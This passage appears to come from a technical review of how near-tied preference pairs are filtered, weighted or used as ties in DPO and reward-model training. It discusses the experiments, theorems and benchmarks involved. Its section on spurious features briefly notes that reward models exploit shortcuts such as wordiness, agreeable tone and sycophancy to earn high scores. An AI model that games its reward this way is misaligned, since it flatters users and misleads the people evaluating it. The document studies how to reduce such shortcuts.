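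The rule probably removed the largest share of data from the DPO stage. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all its preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. Touvron and colleagues had reported for Llama 2 that the share of close pairs rose as the chat models improved. But Meta gave Llama 3's raters more complex prompts as the model got better, which may have kept the responses further apart.

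The rule also depends on the raters' grades, not on how alike the two texts are. Raters could edit the winning response to improve it, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. If the edit corrects one wrong date, the two texts are almost identical, but it is clear which one is better, and the pair stays in the training set.

Alibaba's Qwen2 team avoided most near-ties in one stage of training. The current model generated several responses to each prompt, and the team paired the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. This still produces a near-tie when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, which happens most on easy prompts.

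More recent developers mostly do the same, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer3-Preference. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which uses DPO to make language models safer, keeps a pair only if the safety scores of the two responses differ by more than a threshold and the preferred response is acceptably safe. The second condition removes pairs of two harmful answers, however far apart their scores are. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which develops text-recognition models, includes a pair whose better response scores at least 900 if the other response scores at least 200 points lower.

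*P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, started with 5,733 pairs and filtered them by the gap between the log-probabilities that the reference model assigned to the two responses. The researchers kept the central 95% of the distribution of gaps and dropped both extremes, because they considered pairs with very large gaps in either direction less useful for training. This filter would normally keep a pair of equally probable responses. But the gap measures which response the reference model is more likely to write, not which is better, so it is a poor guide to near-ties in quality.

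### Close pairs against equal numbers of clear pairs

One way to test the value of close pairs is to train one model on close pairs and another on the same number of clear ones. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which a language model had rated each response. In about half of the pairs, the two ratings were less than one point apart. They divided the pairs into three groups by rating difference, drew 5,000 from each group and trained the open model LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on each sample.

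The wider the difference in ratings between the paired responses, the better the trained model did on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares that model's answers with those of a strong reference model. The model trained on the closest pairs also had a higher training loss and smaller reward gaps. Neither result is evidence of harm, because the correct gap between nearly equal responses is small, so the win rates are the better evidence.

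*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports a similar result for pairs built from a reward model's scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 34.63% on a length-corrected version of the test when it was trained on pairs of one response two standard deviations above the average score and another one standard deviation above it. Pairs with larger gaps did significantly better. In most cases the best pairs combined a response two standard deviations above the average with one two standard deviations below it, and these also did better than pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The largest available gap is therefore not always best, perhaps because the most extreme scores are more often the reward model's mistakes.

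In these experiments, pairs with small gaps improved the model less than pairs with larger gaps did, but no type of pair left it worse than it was before DPO.

Researchers also disagree about which gap to measure. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that earlier studies recommended opposite rules. Some favoured pairs with a large gap according to a separate reward model, a sign that one response is clearly better. Others favoured pairs with a small gap according to the language model in training, a sign that the model has not yet learned the difference.

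Huang and colleagues combine the two by subtracting the size of the language model's gap from the size of the reward model's gap and keeping the pairs with the highest differences. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on the top 40% of pairs under each rule and on a random 40%, so the number of pairs was equal. Their combined rule gave the best results.

The combined rule is designed for a loss that can only widen gaps. Suppose a reward model gives two responses a gap of 0.1, but the language model's gap has drifted to 2. The pair gets a value of 0.1 − 2 = −1.9 and goes to the bottom of the list. This makes sense under DPO, because training on the pair with a named winner would at best leave the gap unchanged. With a tie label, the same pair would be among the most useful in the dataset, since the label would pull the gap back toward 0.

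### Dropping close pairs from an existing dataset

Experiments that compare equal numbers of pairs help a developer decide which labels to buy. A developer who already has a dataset needs to know whether training on its close pairs is worse than leaving them out. The way to test this is to train once on the full dataset and once on what remains after filtering.

*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a small version of this test for image generators. The researchers used a reward model to score four images per prompt, which gives six possible pairs. They then trained with DPO on all six pairs, on only the pair with the largest gap, or on only the pair with the smallest. The largest-gap pair gave the best results, followed by all six pairs and then the smallest-gap pair. This suggests that at least some of the five pairs added to the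 largest-gap pair did harm.

The most detailed evidence for text comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. To find the difficult pairs without using ratings, they split the dataset in half, trained a model on one half with DPO and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. Three random splits gave every pair three losses, and they ranked the pairs by the average.

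A pair can have a high loss because the responses are close or because the label contradicts what the model learned from the other pairs. If the model scores the labelled loser 1 point higher than the winner, the loss is 1.313, compared with 0.693 for equal scores. A filter that starts with the highest loss therefore removes pairs with apparently reversed labels before near-ties.

Gao and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs from Argilla, a data-labelling company. Training on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or the easiest 60% of the Argilla data produced better models than training on the full dataset. The researchers call this method Selective DPO and report win rates 9 to 16 percentage points above plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Showing the model the remaining pairs in order of difficulty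 rather than at random made little difference, so most of the gain came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

The result has not transferred reliably. Pang and colleagues included Selective DPO in their comparison, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, first with and then without the correction for answer length.

| Model and data | Plain DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
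| LLaMA-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4% / 16.8% | 8.9% / 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1% / 4.7% | 3.9% / 5.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4% / 3.6% | 3.1% / 5.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, Argilla | 2.9% / 12.2% | 3.6% / 5.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, data from an earlier study | 19.5% / 20.3% | 3.3% / 1.1% |

In the first row, Selective DPO nearly doubles the uncorrected win rate but slightly lowers the corrected one, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. The last row looks more like a failed training run than a fair measurement. Pang and colleagues were also testing a competing method, although they say they did their best to tune the alternatives. Even so, the table is a reason not to adopt a 50% cut based on one study.

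#### Confidence as a measure of closeness

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) filtered pairs by the confidence of a small language model. They trained the small model on 30% of the human-labelled pairs in a dataset and used it to label the other 70%. Its confidence in a label was the difference between its scores for the two responses. They then trained a larger model with DPO, using either all of these labels or the 30%, 50% or 75% in which the small model was most confident.

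The measure of success was how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's. The table gives the results on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and the average over HH-RLHF and its two parts.

| Training labels | OPT-1.3B, HH-RLHF | OPT-1.3B, average | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5-7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
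| Most confident 30% | 67.7% | 70.0% | 71.3% | 66.9% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 64.0% |
| Most confident 75% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| All of the small model's labels | 65.9% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 60.8% |
| Human labels on all the pairs | 64.4% | 65.7% | 61.8% | 60.4% |

Both larger models improved as the researchers removed more of the uncertain labels, even though this left a much smaller training set. Each model made the same number of passes through its data, so those trained on fewer pairs took fewer training steps. A control trained on a random 30% of the small model's labels would show whether the shorter training contributed to the improvement.

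The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers ran each setting once. Their results for human labels vary widely between experiments. For OPT-1.3B on HH-RLHF, another comparison in the same paper gives 71.5% instead of 64.4%, and for Qwen2.5-7B it gives 71.1% instead of 61.8%. These differences between similar-looking runs are larger than most of the gains from filtering. The steady trend across the four subset sizes is more convincing than any single comparison, and the claim that the confident labels beat human ones is the least secure.

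Weighting pairs worked better than filtering them. Afzali and colleagues multiplied the loss on each pair by 2σ(g) − 1, where g is the difference between the small model's two scores. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.10 at a difference of 0.2, 0.46 at 1 and 0.91 at 3. On HH-RLHF, weighting gave 69.9% for OPT-1.3B and 75.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 67.7% and 71.3% when training on only the most confident 30% of pairs.

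That does not support keeping near-ties, since the weights almost remove them. The weights do keep the pairs of middling confidence, which a 30% cut discards. The researchers also tried σ(g) as the weight, which gives a pair with equal scores a weight of 0.5 instead of 0. With the Qwen models, the average fell from 72.7% to 69.4%, which suggests that the least certain labels did more harm than good.

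#### Exact ties in simulated data

When a computer program acts as the rater, researchers can identify ties exactly. B-Pref, a benchmark for learning from preferences that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2021, uses simulated raters to compare short clips of behavior in control tasks. When the clips' total rewards differ by less than a threshold, one rater answers "equal", which becomes a soft label of 0.5. Another skips the pair when neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold.

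Comparing these raters does not isolate the effect of dropping near-ties instead of labelling them, because the raters act on different pairs. The rater that skips pairs discards two poor clips even if one is much worse, and it names a winner between two good clips that are almost equal. It behaves more like a person who clicks "Both are bad" on Chatbot Arena than one who clicks "Tie".

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) directly compared leaving ties out of the Bradley–Terry loss with including them at a label of 0.5. The experiments used preferences to train world models, which predict what happens next in a simulated environment. A program compared two predictions and preferred the one closer to the truth, and a tie meant that both were equally far from it. Both methods had a budget of 10,000 labels, and each run was repeated with five random seeds.

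The table shows the final prediction error (lower is better) with 95% confidence intervals. One version of the method drew its comparisons evenly, and the other, RENEW, concentrated them on situations where the model was uncertain.

| Environment and method | Ties left out | Ties labelled 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, even sampling | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.001 |
| Maze, RENEW | 0.022 ± 0.002 | 0.022 ± 0.001 |
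| Sliding-tile puzzle, even sampling | 1.26 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.02 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle, RENEW | 1.32 ± 0.07 | 1.27 ± 0.07 |
| Sokoban puzzle, even sampling | 0.115 ± 0.025 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
| Sokoban puzzle, RENEW | 0.078 ± 0.020 | 0.085 ± 0.025 |

Including ties lowered the error in three rows, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one. The only large difference, about 25%, is for Sokoban with even sampling, and even there the intervals overlap. Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that their method is not sensitive to whether ties are included, and they leave ties out by default to avoid uninformative gradients.

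The small effect fits the calculation of how much information ties carry, since a tie between truly equal items adds almost nothing to the estimate of their gap. In a puzzle with few possible outcomes, the two predictions may even be identical, in which case the model always scores them equally and a label of 0.5 produces no gradient. Ties between different chatbot responses can have more effect, because the model may have learned to score the responses differently. The experiment also has no wrong labels, so it doesn't test what happens when a rater has to pick a winner between two equal items.

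### Wrong labels and hard pairs

A filter can help by removing wrong labels, or by removing correctly labelled pairs that are hard to learn from. The remedy for wrong labels is better raters or more labels per pair, and once the labels are right there is no reason to discard the pairs. The remedy for hard pairs with correct labels is a different loss or a larger model.

Gao and colleagues argue that their difficult pairs are not mainly mislabelled. They sorted the Argilla data by difficulty, reversed the labels on the hardest 40% and trained Mistral-7B again. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that label noise was not the primary cause of the drop.

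This test can detect labelling errors only in groups where more than half the labels are wrong. If 30% of the labels in a group are wrong, reversing them all makes 70% wrong. If half are wrong, as one would expect when raters guess between equal responses, reversing them all still leaves half wrong. The result therefore rules out reversed labels on most of the difficult pairs, but it is what one would expect if their labels were random.

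Other evidence from the same study suggests that both problems are present. Difficult pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabelled pairs, than on the cleaner Argilla data, so wrong labels probably account for part of the harm. Larger models could also make use of more of the difficult pairs. Among Qwen-2.5 models trained on the Argilla data, the best share of pairs to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A random label is equally arbitrary for every model, so the pairs between those two points probably contain real distinctions that the smaller model could not learn. The two percentages are approximate, since they come from curves fitted to ten runs per model and differ by about 1,200 pairs.

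The method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) reverses the DPO update on pairs whose labels are probably the wrong way round, and applies a tie loss to ambiguous pairs so that the model doesn't learn an arbitrary preference from them. It does not act on pairs when its confidence is low. When the researchers removed one component at a time, performance fell much more without the reversal step than without the tie step.

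This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' failed reversal, because they reversed every label in the hardest 40%, while PLC-DPO reverses only those that look wrong. Together the two experiments suggest that a minority of labels are backwards and cause much of the harm, while near-ties cause less. If so, a developer who drops all close pairs to get rid of bad labels also removes many harmless pairs. The worst labels may not be on close pairs at all, since a careless rater can also reverse a clear preference.

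The confidence filter of Afzali and colleagues can't separate the effect of dropping near-tied pairs from the effect of dropping wrong labels. Their small models agreed with the human labels on HH-RLHF only about 64% of the time, so more than a third of the training labels were wrong by that standard. A small difference between a model's two scores means that the model is uncertain, not that the responses are equally good, so dropping those pairs mostly removes unreliable labels. Training on the same pairs with human labels would test whether the pairs themselves were the problem.

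#### When a correct label still does harm

DPO can also fail on a close pair with a correct label. Its loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the preferred response changes relative to that of the rejected one. If training lowers the first by 5 and the second by 8, the loss falls, even though the model has become less likely to write the preferred response. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and Pang and colleagues cite several studies that observed it on pairs of similar responses.

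Similar texts make the problem worse because they share many words. Training raises the probability of a shared word in the preferred response and lowers it in the rejected one, so the two changes partly cancel. Meta saw a related problem with the formatting tokens that appear in every response. When the DPO loss included them, Llama 3 sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, so Meta excluded them from the loss. Meta also added a small term that rewards the model for assigning high probability to the preferred response.

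This kind of harm doesn't depend on whether the rater was right, and it doesn't arise in a reward model, which scores responses rather than writing them. Evidence that close pairs hurt DPO is therefore weak support for dropping them from reward-model training, though Meta applied the same rule to both.

Pang and colleagues tested MixDPO, which keeps the close pairs but doesn't use the DPO loss on them. It trains on clear pairs with DPO, then on close pairs with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to write the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. The idea is that the better of two good answers is still a good example to copy, even if the comparison is unreliable.

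The table shows LLaMA-3-8B's scores on AlpacaEval 2 when the researchers moved more or fewer of the closest pairs from DPO to supervised fine-tuning. The starting model scored 3.7% with length correction and 10.2% without it.

| Pairs moved to supervised fine-tuning | Difference in ratings | Corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO, random order) | – | 9.4% | 16.8% |
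| 7,387 (12%) | Below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| 18,653 (31%) | Below 1 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| 30,653 (50%) | Below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Moving the closest eighth of the pairs helped, but moving half of them made the model worse than plain DPO. The corrected win rate in the last row is almost the same as the starting model's. One explanation is that the model loses the benefit of DPO on pairs with differences of 0.5 to 1.5. Another is that supervised fine-tuning comes last, and enough of it undoes what DPO taught. The table isn't enough to tell which is right, but under either explanation the best cut-off is narrow.

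In a further comparison, the researchers ran the same DPO stage on clear pairs and then either stopped or continued with supervised fine-tuning on the close ones. Continuing improved the corrected win rate noticeably, while the uncorrected rate stayed roughly the same. This is the most direct evidence that the close pairs contained something useful. The model learned from them how to write a good answer, but nothing about which of two similar answers people prefer.

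The advantage also depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, Pang and colleagues' method won 16.6% of comparisons with LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 20.4% for plain DPO and 20.5% for Selective DPO, although they describe their method as consistently better than the alternatives.

### Why most tests miss harm on ties

Nearly all tests of a reward model count how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. Most of these tests, including RewardBench, contain no ties, so they can show that dropping near-ties from training improved the ranking of clear pairs, but not how it affected the scores of equally good responses.

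Applying the same filter to the test set raises accuracy even if the model is unchanged. For example, if Meta had tested its Llama 2 helpfulness reward model on only the top two grades, accuracy would have been at least 67.5% instead of 63.2%. Accuracy before and after filtering the training data is therefore comparable only if both models are tested on the same set.

In Chen and colleagues' translation experiment, plain DPO trained without ties recognised only about half as many ties as the version also trained on tied pairs. It would still have scored higher than that version on a benchmark of clear pairs.

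Tests of finished language models have a similar limitation. Gao and colleagues and Pang and colleagues relied mainly on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2, which judges one answer to each of 805 prompts. A model that has learned an arbitrary preference for one of several equally good answers loses variety, but each answer is as good as before, so the judge would have no reason to mark it down.

The Ties category of RewardBench 2 tests whether the spread of scores among the correct answers to a prompt is smaller than the gap between the correct and incorrect answers.

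Suppose the prompt is to name a color of the rainbow and the answers are "red", "green" and "brown". One reward model scores them 5, 2 and 1, and another scores them 3.2, 3 and 1. Both rank each correct answer above "brown", so they have the same pairwise accuracy. The first fails the test for spread because its two correct answers are 3 points apart, while "green" is only 1 point above "brown". The second passes because its correct answers are 0.2 points apart and "green" is 2 points above "brown". With the penalty strength β at 0.5, the ideal language model trained on the first set of scores would multiply the odds of "red" over "green" by about 400, compared with 1.5 for the second set.

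The other categories of RewardBench 2 don't measure this, because a reward model only has to give the one good response the highest of four scores, by any margin. That helps explain why the model ranked first overall did not have the best score on Ties. However, Ties has only 102 prompts, so a score near 80 has a standard error of about four points if each prompt is roughly a pass or a fail, and small differences between models mean little.

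The Ties category also covers only one source of near-ties. Its prompts have answers that are plainly correct or incorrect, so it tests whether a model gives equally correct answers similar scores. It doesn't test pairs in which one response is slightly better or pairs on which raters firmly disagree. A reward model could do well on Ties and still give two essays very different scores when raters only slightly prefer one.

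## Tied pairs as a guard against spurious features

Dropping near-tied pairs also discards evidence about which properties of a response should not affect its score. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so in many datasets the longer response tends to win. Length is then a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the better response in the training data but does not make it better. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that models exploit to earn high scores.

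When the preferred response is both better and longer, the label doesn't show whether quality or length led to the preference. A tie between a long response and a short one helps separate the two, because the extra length did not change the verdict.

### A reward with two features

Suppose a reward model computes the score of a response as

r = w_q × quality + w_l × length,

and training has to find the two weights. In every clear pair, the winner is one unit better and one unit longer than the loser, so the reward gap is w_q + w_l. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on this sum. If both weights start at 0, the optimizer raises them by equal amounts, and when the gap reaches 3, each weight is 1.5.

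This model ranks every training pair correctly, but it can rank a worse answer higher because it is longer. If one answer is one unit better than another but two units shorter, its score is 1.5 lower, and the model gives the worse answer an 82% chance of winning. More training pairs of the same kind would only raise both weights further.

The developer now adds a tied pair of equally good responses, one a unit longer than the other, and includes it twice, once with each response as the winner. Quality cancels out, so the gap is w_l. At w_l = 1.5, the gradient with respect to w_l is −0.18 for the copy in which the longer response wins and +0.82 for the copy in which the shorter one wins. The average is +0.32, so the optimizer reduces the length weight. The average loss on the two copies does not depend on w_q. It is 0.951 at this point and reaches its minimum, 0.693, at a gap of 0.

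As the length weight w_l falls, the optimizer raises the quality weight w_q to keep the scores in clear pairs apart. With equal numbers of tied and clear pairs and a score gap of 3 on the clear pairs, the downward push on w_l from the ties balances the upward push from the clear pairs when w_l is about 0.19 and w_q is 2.81. The model now gives the better but shorter answer a 92% chance of winning.

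The developer can also include the tie once, with a randomly chosen winner, and get the same push on average. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call the method tie training, and their version uses random winners.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Moya and colleagues (ICML 2026) begin by proving that ordinary preference training generally puts weight on spurious features, even with unlimited data. The proof covers log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant. For these models, DPO amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the winner's and loser's features. The same analysis applies to a linear reward model, with β equal to 1.

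The two main assumptions are that spurious features have no effect on people's preferences and that reward gaps stay well below 1, so that a straight line can approximate the S-shaped σ. The approximation is off by less than 0.02 for gaps up to 1, and by almost 0.12 at a gap of 2.

Their general solution uses matrices, but for two features it reduces to one line. Let m_q and m_l be the average amounts by which winners exceed losers in quality and length, and let c be the average product of the two differences. If both differences have a mean square of 1 and β is 1, training settles at

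w_l = 2(m_l − c × m_q) / (1 − c²).

The first term in the brackets reflects winners being longer on average. The second arises because quality and length differences are correlated, which can shift weight from one feature to the other. With m_q = m_l = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the length weight is 0.267, the same as the quality weight. None of these quantities depends on the number of pairs, so more data from the same source does not change the weight.

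Under the theorem, a spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, which allows for cases where the two terms cancel. They cancel, for example, under the field's standard assumption that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge quality alone. In that case m_l equals c × m_q, which is 0.1 in the example, so the length weight is 0 and the quality weight is 0.4. The same holds for the exact logistic loss, because the model can then represent the true preferences.

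One of the researchers' simulations used raters of this kind. The spurious weights rose early in training and then gradually fell, but they were still above the predicted level after 15,000 steps. The researchers attributed this to gaps that had grown too large for the approximation to hold.

Something else must therefore cause spurious weights to last. Raters may themselves reward length, which breaks the researchers' first assumption, or the model may detect length more reliably than quality. Training may also stop before the weights have come back down. All of these seem likely in practice, so the conclusion is better supported than the general argument for it. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) contains a similar argument for recommender systems, in which DPO keeps raising the weight on a spurious feature that accompanies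 the winner.

A second theorem splits a model's error on new data into a part caused by limited training data, which shrinks as the training data grow, and a part caused by changed correlations, which does not. This theorem also requires that features and weights be bounded and that the new data not vary too much in directions the training data barely cover. A spurious weight does no harm as long as length and quality stay correlated.

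The third theorem says that ties shrink spurious weights. In the two-feature case, if ties make up a share t of the training set and their length differences have a mean square of s, the formula becomes

w_l = 2(m_l − c × m_q) / (1 + s × t / (1 − t) − c²).

Ties only enlarge the denominator, so the length weight always moves toward 0. With t = 0.3 and s = 5, it falls from 0.267 to 0.069, while the quality weight rises from 0.267 to 0.365. The researchers derive an upper bound of 32% on the share of its original size that the length weight keeps at these settings. In the example it keeps 26%.

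With several spurious features, the theorem needs an extra condition, which excludes sets of ties that happen to increase the model's reliance on those features. Variety among the ties also matters. If the longer response in every tie also has more bullet points, the model can score both responses equally by putting a positive weight on length and a negative one on bullet points. Ties in which length and bullet points vary separately prevent this.

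### Tests on a neural network and a language model

Moya and colleagues tested whether the mechanism holds outside the linear theory by training a small neural network on simulated pairs. Each item had a hidden quality, a set of causal features that reflected it with noise, and a set of spurious features that correlated with it during training. A fixed random network mixed the features together, so the model's input did not identify which were causal and which were spurious. In the hardest test, the correlation between the spurious features and quality was reversed.

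A network trained only on clear pairs got about 25% of these reversed pairs right, much worse than guessing, and it did no better with 128,000 training pairs than with 2,000. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs. As the theory predicts, ties made little difference in small training sets, where most of the error comes from limited data. Adding ties did not reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

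The setup almost guarantees that a model will rely on the spurious features. According to the published settings, one of them follows quality with very little noise while the causal features are noisy, so the model that best predicts the training labels would depend heavily on that spurious feature. The 25% figure therefore shows how bad the problem can get, but it is weak evidence of how bad the problem usually is.

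The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers wrote pairs of hotel descriptions and trained the model with DPO to choose between them. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also included seven irrelevant details, such as the street number, lobby size and number of employees. In the 5,000 clear training pairs, these details had a 0.99 correlation with quality.

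Each tie consisted of two hotels of nearly equal quality, with a random label. In the "strong contrast" ties, one randomly chosen hotel got the best irrelevant details and the other got the worst. In the "weak contrast" ties, the details followed quality, as in the clear pairs, so two similar hotels had similar details. Ties made up 30% of the training set, or about 2,100 pairs in addition to the clear ones. The table shows how often the model chose the better of two hotels in 2,000 test pairs of each kind.

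| Training | Details follow quality, as in training | Details unrelated to quality | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Strong-contrast ties added | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Weak-contrast ties added | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The ties raised accuracy on reversed pairs by more than 22 points without lowering accuracy on familiar pairs. Since the two sets of ties were the same size, extra training data can't explain the ten-point difference between them on reversed pairs. Even the weak-contrast ties helped considerably, perhaps because random labels on near-equal hotels regularize the model in general.

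The model trained on strong-contrast ties did better when the details were reversed than when they were random, which suggests that it still gave them a small weight. With a small weight, reversed details only weaken the correct preference, whereas random details can change which of two similar hotels the model prefers. The 74.0% for clear pairs is also uncertain, because the paper gives separate accuracies of 74.5% and 77.8% for the cases where the first and the second hotel was better, and an average can't be lower than both.

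A small share of ties was enough for much of the gain. In a separate set of runs with five random seeds, accuracy on reversed pairs rose by 11.4 points when ties made up 10% of the training set and by 22.3 points when they made up 50%. Results also varied less between seeds as the share of ties grew.

### Choosing which ties to add

Training on a tie changes the model only if the model scores the two responses differently. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to pick a small number of ties from a large pool. They first train a model on the clear pairs alone, then estimate how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features.

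For a log-linear model, the estimate has two factors. The first is the strength of the push, which is proportional to tanh(Δ/2), where Δ is the gap the trained model gives the tied pair. The strength is 0 when the gap is 0 and levels off at large gaps. The second is the direction of the push after the remaining weights have adjusted to it. If this direction is wrong, the tie increases the model's reliance on spurious features. The researchers prove that, for a given number of ties, choosing those with the largest estimates is best, as long as their total weight in training is small.

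Calculating the direction takes a lot of computation and requires knowing the spurious features. A rule that takes less computation is to choose the ties with the largest score gaps, whichever response is ahead. This requires only scoring each response. If the differences between tied responses follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same pattern of variation as the training data, this is the best rule that uses only the gaps. The expected benefit of a tie with gap Δ is proportional to Δ × tanh(Δ/2), so a tie with a gap of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5.

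Huang and colleagues' filter, which selects pairs with a named winner, puts these same pairs last.

The researchers made their candidate ties by rewriting the preferred response in a clear pair to change its spurious features while keeping its content roughly the same. They report that, in linear models, neural networks and language models, their rules matched the reductions from randomly chosen ties while using fewer ties.

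Earlier methods also added pairs without a real winner. RRM, a 2025 method for training reward models, includes neutral pairs with soft labels. Moya and colleagues call it complementary to their own method, which uses named winners and DPO. Training on a pair twice, with each response named the winner once, gives the same loss as a soft label of 0.5, so the two methods are more alike than they seem. Another 2025 method, by Kim and others, adds rewritten responses specifically to counter length bias. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, both methods keep many added pairs even after filtering, which increases the compute needed for training.

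### Random winners and slight winners

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that adding tied pairs to plain DPO slightly lowered the quality of translations and summaries. But their tied pairs still had a slight winner, the response with the higher automatic score, and they tested the models on the same kind of data they had trained them on.

Labelling one response in a tied pair as the slight winner is harmless if the choice is unrelated to the spurious features. If the slight winner tends to be the longer response, the labels add to the bias that the ties should remove. The table continues the two-feature example, with 30% ties, and varies how often the longer response wins a tie.

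| Tied pairs in training | Length weight | Quality weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| Longer response wins 50% | 0.069 | 0.365 |
| Longer response wins 60% | 0.202 | 0.299 |
| Longer response wins 70% | 0.334 | 0.233 |

At a 65% lean, the ties no longer reduce the length weight, and beyond that they increase it. A lean of this size is plausible, since irrelevant cues such as length can decide a close comparison. Looking harder for the true winner of a near-tie is therefore a risky alternative to tie training. It takes more work, and spurious features can easily sway the judgment.

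Tie labels that lean against the favoured style cause a different problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels the response with the less favoured style as the winner of every tie, and weights the ties so that the average style difference across all the training data is 0. In the two-feature formula, this removes m_l but not the term c × m_q, so the length weight ends up below 0 and the model penalizes length. The paper reports that this leakage remains and relies on limited training to contain it. NVIDIA's instruction to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses also pushes the length weight down, but nothing controls how strongly. Balanced labels need no such tuning, because they stop pushing the weight when it reaches 0.

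For Chen and colleagues' summaries, the direction of the labels probably mattered little, since reversing all of them made no detectable difference. The choice of test is a better explanation for the results there. If length still correlates with quality in the test data, rewarding length improves a model's accuracy, and a method that removes this preference can only match that accuracy or lower it. The hotel experiment is consistent with this explanation. Strong-contrast ties left accuracy on familiar pairs unchanged, and two mixtures of strong- and weak-contrast ties lowered it by 1.5 and 2.9 points, although both mixtures improved accuracy on reversed pairs by at least 17 points. Chen and colleagues also chose ties with similar scores, without regard to spurious contrast, so their models had less to learn from them. Testing those models on translations whose length doesn't correlate with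 quality would show whether the ties had a benefit that the original tests missed.

### Objections and replies

Tie training assumes that the paired responses are equal in true quality, which nobody can observe directly. Moya and colleagues argue that near-ties are enough if the responses differ much more in spurious features than in quality. Their language-model ties were only near-ties. In the two-feature example, when the tied responses' quality differences have a mean square of 0.1, compared with 5 for length, the final quality weight falls only from 0.365 to 0.349. Moya and colleagues do not determine how large the quality differences can be before the method stops working.

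This reply covers random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose a rater impressed by length calls a long answer equal to a short one that is one unit better in quality. If the long answer is one unit longer, the gap between their scores is w_q − w_l, and the balanced labels push it to 0. The model then learns to value a unit of length as much as a unit of quality, which is the mistake the ties were meant to correct. More careful judges could confirm the ties, but the model would still learn any errors they miss.

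Constructing ties is also difficult, and the researchers describe doing it at scale as an open problem. If the developer knows the spurious feature, rewriting a response to change only that feature produces a tie. If the developer only suspects certain features, such as length or formatting, they can vary each one while keeping the content the same. If the developer has no particular feature in mind, pairing responses across different prompts can vary many features at once. Two answers to some other question are about equally useless for the current prompt, however much they differ in length and style, so they can be treated as a tie.

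Unlike pairs in which the better response is the shorter one, ties can also reduce weights on features that nobody has thought of, provided the tied responses differ in them. The hotel experiment gives only limited support for this, because the strong-contrast ties varied the same seven details that the test reversed. The weak-contrast ties, which the researchers did not aim at those details, recovered a little over half of the gain.

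The experiments are also small and artificial. The largest model has about a billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the rule that decided which hotel was better. They argue that only a controlled setup can test the mechanism, because causal and spurious features are entangled in real preference data, and they call trials on natural data an important next step. The theory also assumes score gaps well below 1, but plain DPO can produce much larger ones, as in Chen and colleagues' translation experiment. At such gaps the formulas no longer predict the weights, although a tie with balanced labels still pulls the two scores together.
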